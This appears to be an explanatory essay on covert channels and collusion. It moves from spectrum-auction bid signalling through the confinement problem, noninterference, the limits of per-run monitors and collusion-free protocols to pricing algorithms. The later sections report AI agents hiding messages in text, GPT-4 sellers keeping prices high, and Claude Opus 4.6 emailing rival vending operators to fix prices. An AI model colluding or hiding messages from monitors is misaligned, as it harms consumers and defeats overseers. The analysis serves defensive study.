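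A choice among n options that an observer can tell apart carries at most log₂ n bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Three free digits have 1,000 possible values, so they carry about 10 bits, and naming one of 493 markets takes only 8.9 bits. If a company can choose only among nine amounts, each bid carries about 3.2 bits, so the company would need three bids to name a market. Some messages would also cost it more than others, because the top amount nearly doubles the price, whereas the last three digits never added more than $999.

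Honest bidders gave up little, since about 99 percent of bids in both auctions were for the lowest amount on the menu. In a 2008 auction, the FCC reduced the menu to a single amount for most licences, so the choice of amount carried no information, and to three amounts for one group, so each choice could carry 1.6 bits.

But companies still chose which licences to bid on, and a choice among 493 markets carries as much information as a market number typed into a bid. In the 2006 auction, for example, T-Mobile had led in Hawaii for about 60 rounds when Cavalier Wireless outbid it. T-Mobile retook Hawaii and in the same round bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was leading and T-Mobile had never bid. Cavalier took Columbia back in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again.

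In 2008, the FCC therefore also kept bidders' names secret until the auction ended, so a company could no longer be sure whom it was punishing. Bajari and Yeo found 17 episodes of apparent retaliation in that auction by their strictest definition, compared with 38 in 2006. By their loosest definition, they found 275, compared with 317 in 2006. They warn that the licences and the industry had also changed, so they can't attribute the difference to secrecy alone. Secrecy also deprived honest bidders of useful information. Some small companies objected that their lenders used the names of rival bidders to judge what the licences were worth.

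### The confinement problem

Computer scientists had studied the same difficulty since 1973, when Butler Lampson published *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Suppose a customer gives her financial records to a tax program that somebody else wrote. The program could pass her records to its owner, generally without leaving any sign, whereas if it calculated her tax wrongly, she would have the wrong result as evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

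In lecture slides on Lampson's note, Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, distinguishes three kinds of channel:

- Legitimate channels are the outputs a program is supposed to produce.
- Storage channels are places where it can write information explicitly, such as files.
- Covert channels are mechanisms that nobody intended for communication, such as how heavily the program loads the computer, or when it does something.

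The tax program has to send its owner a bill, which is a legitimate output. If the program may charge any amount from €10.00 to €19.99, the bill can carry about 10 bits, enough to reveal an income of up to €100,000 to the nearest €100. A fixed charge of €15 would prevent this, but the owner could no longer charge more for complicated tax returns. If the program may also choose the minute of the day when it sends the bill, the time can carry another 10 bits, so the customer has to fix the time as well as the amount. A designer must control every difference an observer could notice, including those the designer doesn't think of as outputs.

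### Why checking one run at a time fails

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, which requires that a secret have no effect on what an observer sees. Suppose the secret is whether the customer is in debt. The owner already knows whether the customer's tax return is short or long, and the program may charge €15 or €20. The table shows the bills from two versions of the program.

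| In debt? | Tax return | Bill from program A | Bill from program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Short | €15 | €15 |
| Yes | Short | €15 | €20 |
| No | Long | €20 | €20 |
| Yes | Long | €20 | €15 |

Both programs charge only permitted amounts, but Program A satisfies noninterference and Program B doesn't. Program A's bill depends only on the length of the return. With Program B, an owner who knows the return was short can tell from a €20 bill that the customer is in debt.

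No rule that judges one run at a time can separate programs that leak from those that don't. Such a rule classifies each run as good or bad and approves a program if all its possible runs are good.

1. The rule must approve a program that always charges €15 and a program that always charges €20, since neither reveals anything.
2. Every run in which the bill is €15 or €20 must therefore be good, whatever the secret and the length of the return.
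3. All of program B's runs are of this kind, so the rule approves program B too.

Schneider's monitors therefore can't enforce noninterference without also blocking harmless programs.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of rules like this. An ordinary rule about runs is the set of runs it allows. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so whether a program satisfies it can depend on all the program's possible runs together. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and in the example two runs that differ only in the secret are enough to show that program B violates it.

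A designer who can restart a program can look for such a pair by running it once with the real records and again with different ones, then comparing the bills. If the bills differ for returns of the same length, the program leaks. Matching bills rule out a leak only for the inputs she tried.

She can get a stronger guarantee by running two separate copies of the program. One receives the real records and returns the tax calculation to the customer alone. The other receives invented records and the true length of the return, and only its bill goes to the owner. The bill then can't depend on the customer's debts, whatever the program does, as long as the copies can't communicate and the owner can't observe anything about the first copy.

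This works because the bill doesn't need to depend on the secret. But in an auction, a bid is useless to the seller unless it depends on what the licence is worth to the bidder. So the seller can't require noninterference and has to decide how much information to let through.

### What a narrow channel costs

The head office's budget problem can show how much useful work a designer loses by narrowing a channel. The right budget is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 million, and only the manager knows it. This time the manager wants exactly what the office wants, but a competitor can see the chosen budget, and the office worries that the manager might use it to pass secrets to the competitor.

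Suppose the office divides the range into n equal intervals and permits only the midpoint of each. An honest manager chooses the nearest permitted amount, and the expected loss is 1/(12n²).

| Permitted amounts | Most that one choice can carry | Expected loss with an honest manager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.0208 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.0052 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.0013 |

Each further bit cuts the loss to a quarter, but a dishonest manager can use that bit to reveal a secret. If the office considers each bit that might leak as bad as a loss of 0.01, it should choose the number of permitted amounts, n, to minimise 1/(12n²) + 0.01 log₂ n. The best choice is n = 3, for a total of about 0.025.

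A short menu also makes secret messages distort the budget more. If the manager may choose any whole number of euros, it can get the budget right to within €1,000 and use the last three digits for a message without anyone noticing. With eight permitted amounts, a manager that uses its choice to send three bits unrelated to the project raises the expected loss from 0.0013 to 0.165, twice the loss from a fixed budget of 0.5. If the office later learns what each project needed, it will soon see that something is wrong.

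Smaller messages are harder to notice. The manager could number the eight amounts and choose the nearest even-numbered one for yes or the nearest odd-numbered one for no. That sends one bit at an expected loss of 0.006. At one bit a week, the manager could pass on a six-digit number in 20 weeks.

### Protocols that leave no room for hidden messages

In poker, two players who secretly tell each other their cards have an advantage over the rest. When people play over a network without a trusted dealer, their computers can deal the cards by exchanging encrypted messages. But encryption needs random numbers, and a cheat can choose numbers that look random but encode his cards.

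Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent one. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) gives the example of a photographer in a censored country who sends a portrait of a middle-aged man. The hidden message is 0 if the thirtieth hair from the left is white and 1 otherwise. Nobody can reliably detect such a message when ordinary messages vary enough. Experiments suggest that some AI agents can hide messages in ordinary text.

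Lepinski and colleagues showed that a protocol can prevent these messages even though nobody can detect them. It has two phases.

1. Before the game starts, the players make all the random choices they will need, using public announcements and sealed envelopes. Cheats can exchange hidden messages at this stage, but they don't have any cards yet, so they can say nothing useful that they couldn't have said the day before.
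2. During the game, players communicate only by public announcement. For each move a player might choose, there is exactly one message that the others will accept. The player also has to prove that it is the right message without revealing his cards, and there is only one acceptable form of the proof. If he sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

Each player needs a secret key to produce his proofs. If two cheats agreed on their keys in advance, each could use the other's key to extract information hidden in the other's proofs. The sealed envelopes prevent this by making each player's key depend on unpredictable strings of symbols that the other players send him. All the players put their envelopes on the table before anybody opens one, so a player who has read his strings has no envelope left in which to pass them on. One honest player's unpredictable string is enough to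 keep the cheats from knowing each other's keys.

The protocol stops players from communicating except through their moves, but it doesn't restrict which moves they choose. A player who raises by 37 chips instead of 40 may still be signaling to his partner. Lepinski and colleagues compare their protocol with a game run by a trusted dealer, in which each player sits in a cage that blocks all signals except those to and from the dealer. Cheating players can communicate no more in the protocol than they could in that game. To limit their communication further, the designer would have to restrict the permitted raises, much as the FCC restricted bids.

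Even this guarantee depends on strong physical assumptions. The players must have no channels except those the protocol provides, but they could signal by coughing, winking or timing their messages. Lepinski and colleagues admit that preventing this won't be easy. They prove that public announcements alone aren't always enough, so some physically private channel, such as the envelopes, is necessary. The method also requires a finite game in which everyone can see every move. For example, no such protocol exists for a version of poker in which the others see how many cards a player exchanges but not which ones.

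Alwen, Katz and colleagues (2011) note in *Collusion-Preserving Computation* that collusion-free protocols are impossible in general when every pair of participants can talk privately. Participants used these same private channels earlier to replace a trusted mediator, so a designer may have to choose between letting them do without a mediator and keeping them from colluding.

### Coordination without a message

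Agents that can't communicate may still end up acting together. Cramton and Schwartz give an example in which two bidders compete for two identical items. Each bidder values both items equally, at an amount only that bidder knows, and any amount between 0 and 100 is equally likely. The price per item rises from zero until the bidders together want no more than two items.

Suppose a bidder values each of two items at 60, and its rival asks for only one at the start. If the bidder also asks for only one, it gains 60. If it insists on both, it must wait until the price reaches the rival's value, v. It then gains 2 × (60 − v) if v is below 60 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 36. In general, a bidder with value V expects to gain V from settling for one item and V²/100 from insisting on both. Since V is at most 100, settling is never worse.

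Each bidder can predict that the other will reason this way. Both therefore immediately ask for one item, and the seller receives nothing. Removing the last digits of the bids or hiding the bidders' names wouldn't help, because neither bidder needs to tell the other anything.

### Pricing programs

Programs can also learn to keep prices high without a plan to do so. In the best-known experiment, published in 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello simulated markets in which programs repeatedly chose among 15 prices. The programs started with no information about the market, learned by trial and error, and based each price only on the prices in the previous round. They had no other way to communicate.

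The researchers scored profits on a scale where 0 is what competing sellers earn and 100 is the most the sellers could earn by acting as one company. Two programs usually scored between 70 and 90. In the main version, two programs scored 85, three scored 64 and four scored 56. When the researchers forced one of two programs to cut its price for a round, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. These price cuts discouraged competition much as US West's bids in Waterloo did.

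Critics questioned whether this would happen in real markets. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on their prices. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices came much closer to the competitive level if the programs also worked out what they would have earned from prices they hadn't tried. Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov argued that programs may charge high prices because they explore too little, rather than because they have learned sophisticated collusion.

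Language models don't need such long training. In work first circulated in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that sellers run by GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of their instructions changed the prices considerably. In 2025, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues tested language models as sellers in simulated markets where buyers also made offers. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and some models colluded more than others. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported that Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, had emailed competing vending-machine operators and persuaded them to agree on prices.

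These results may not carry over to real markets, which usually have more varied sellers and less stable demand. A high price is also weak evidence of collusion if the model might just be bad at setting prices. Because behavior is sensitive to instructions, it is hard to say how a given model will behave, and a company can't rule out collusion just because its instructions don't mention it.

A regulator can detect some of this behaviour without finding a message. When Calvano and his colleagues' programs kept their prices high, each could have earned more in the current round by undercutting the other. A regulator who knew enough about the sellers' costs could count this missed profit against them, using the test of sellers' regret that Hartline and his colleagues developed.

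Cramton and Schwartz suggested making coordination harder by attracting more bidders. In the 1996 auction, small companies received discounts and loans for the F licences but not for D and E, where the signalling companies paid much less than their rivals. Offering the same help for D and E would have brought in more competition.
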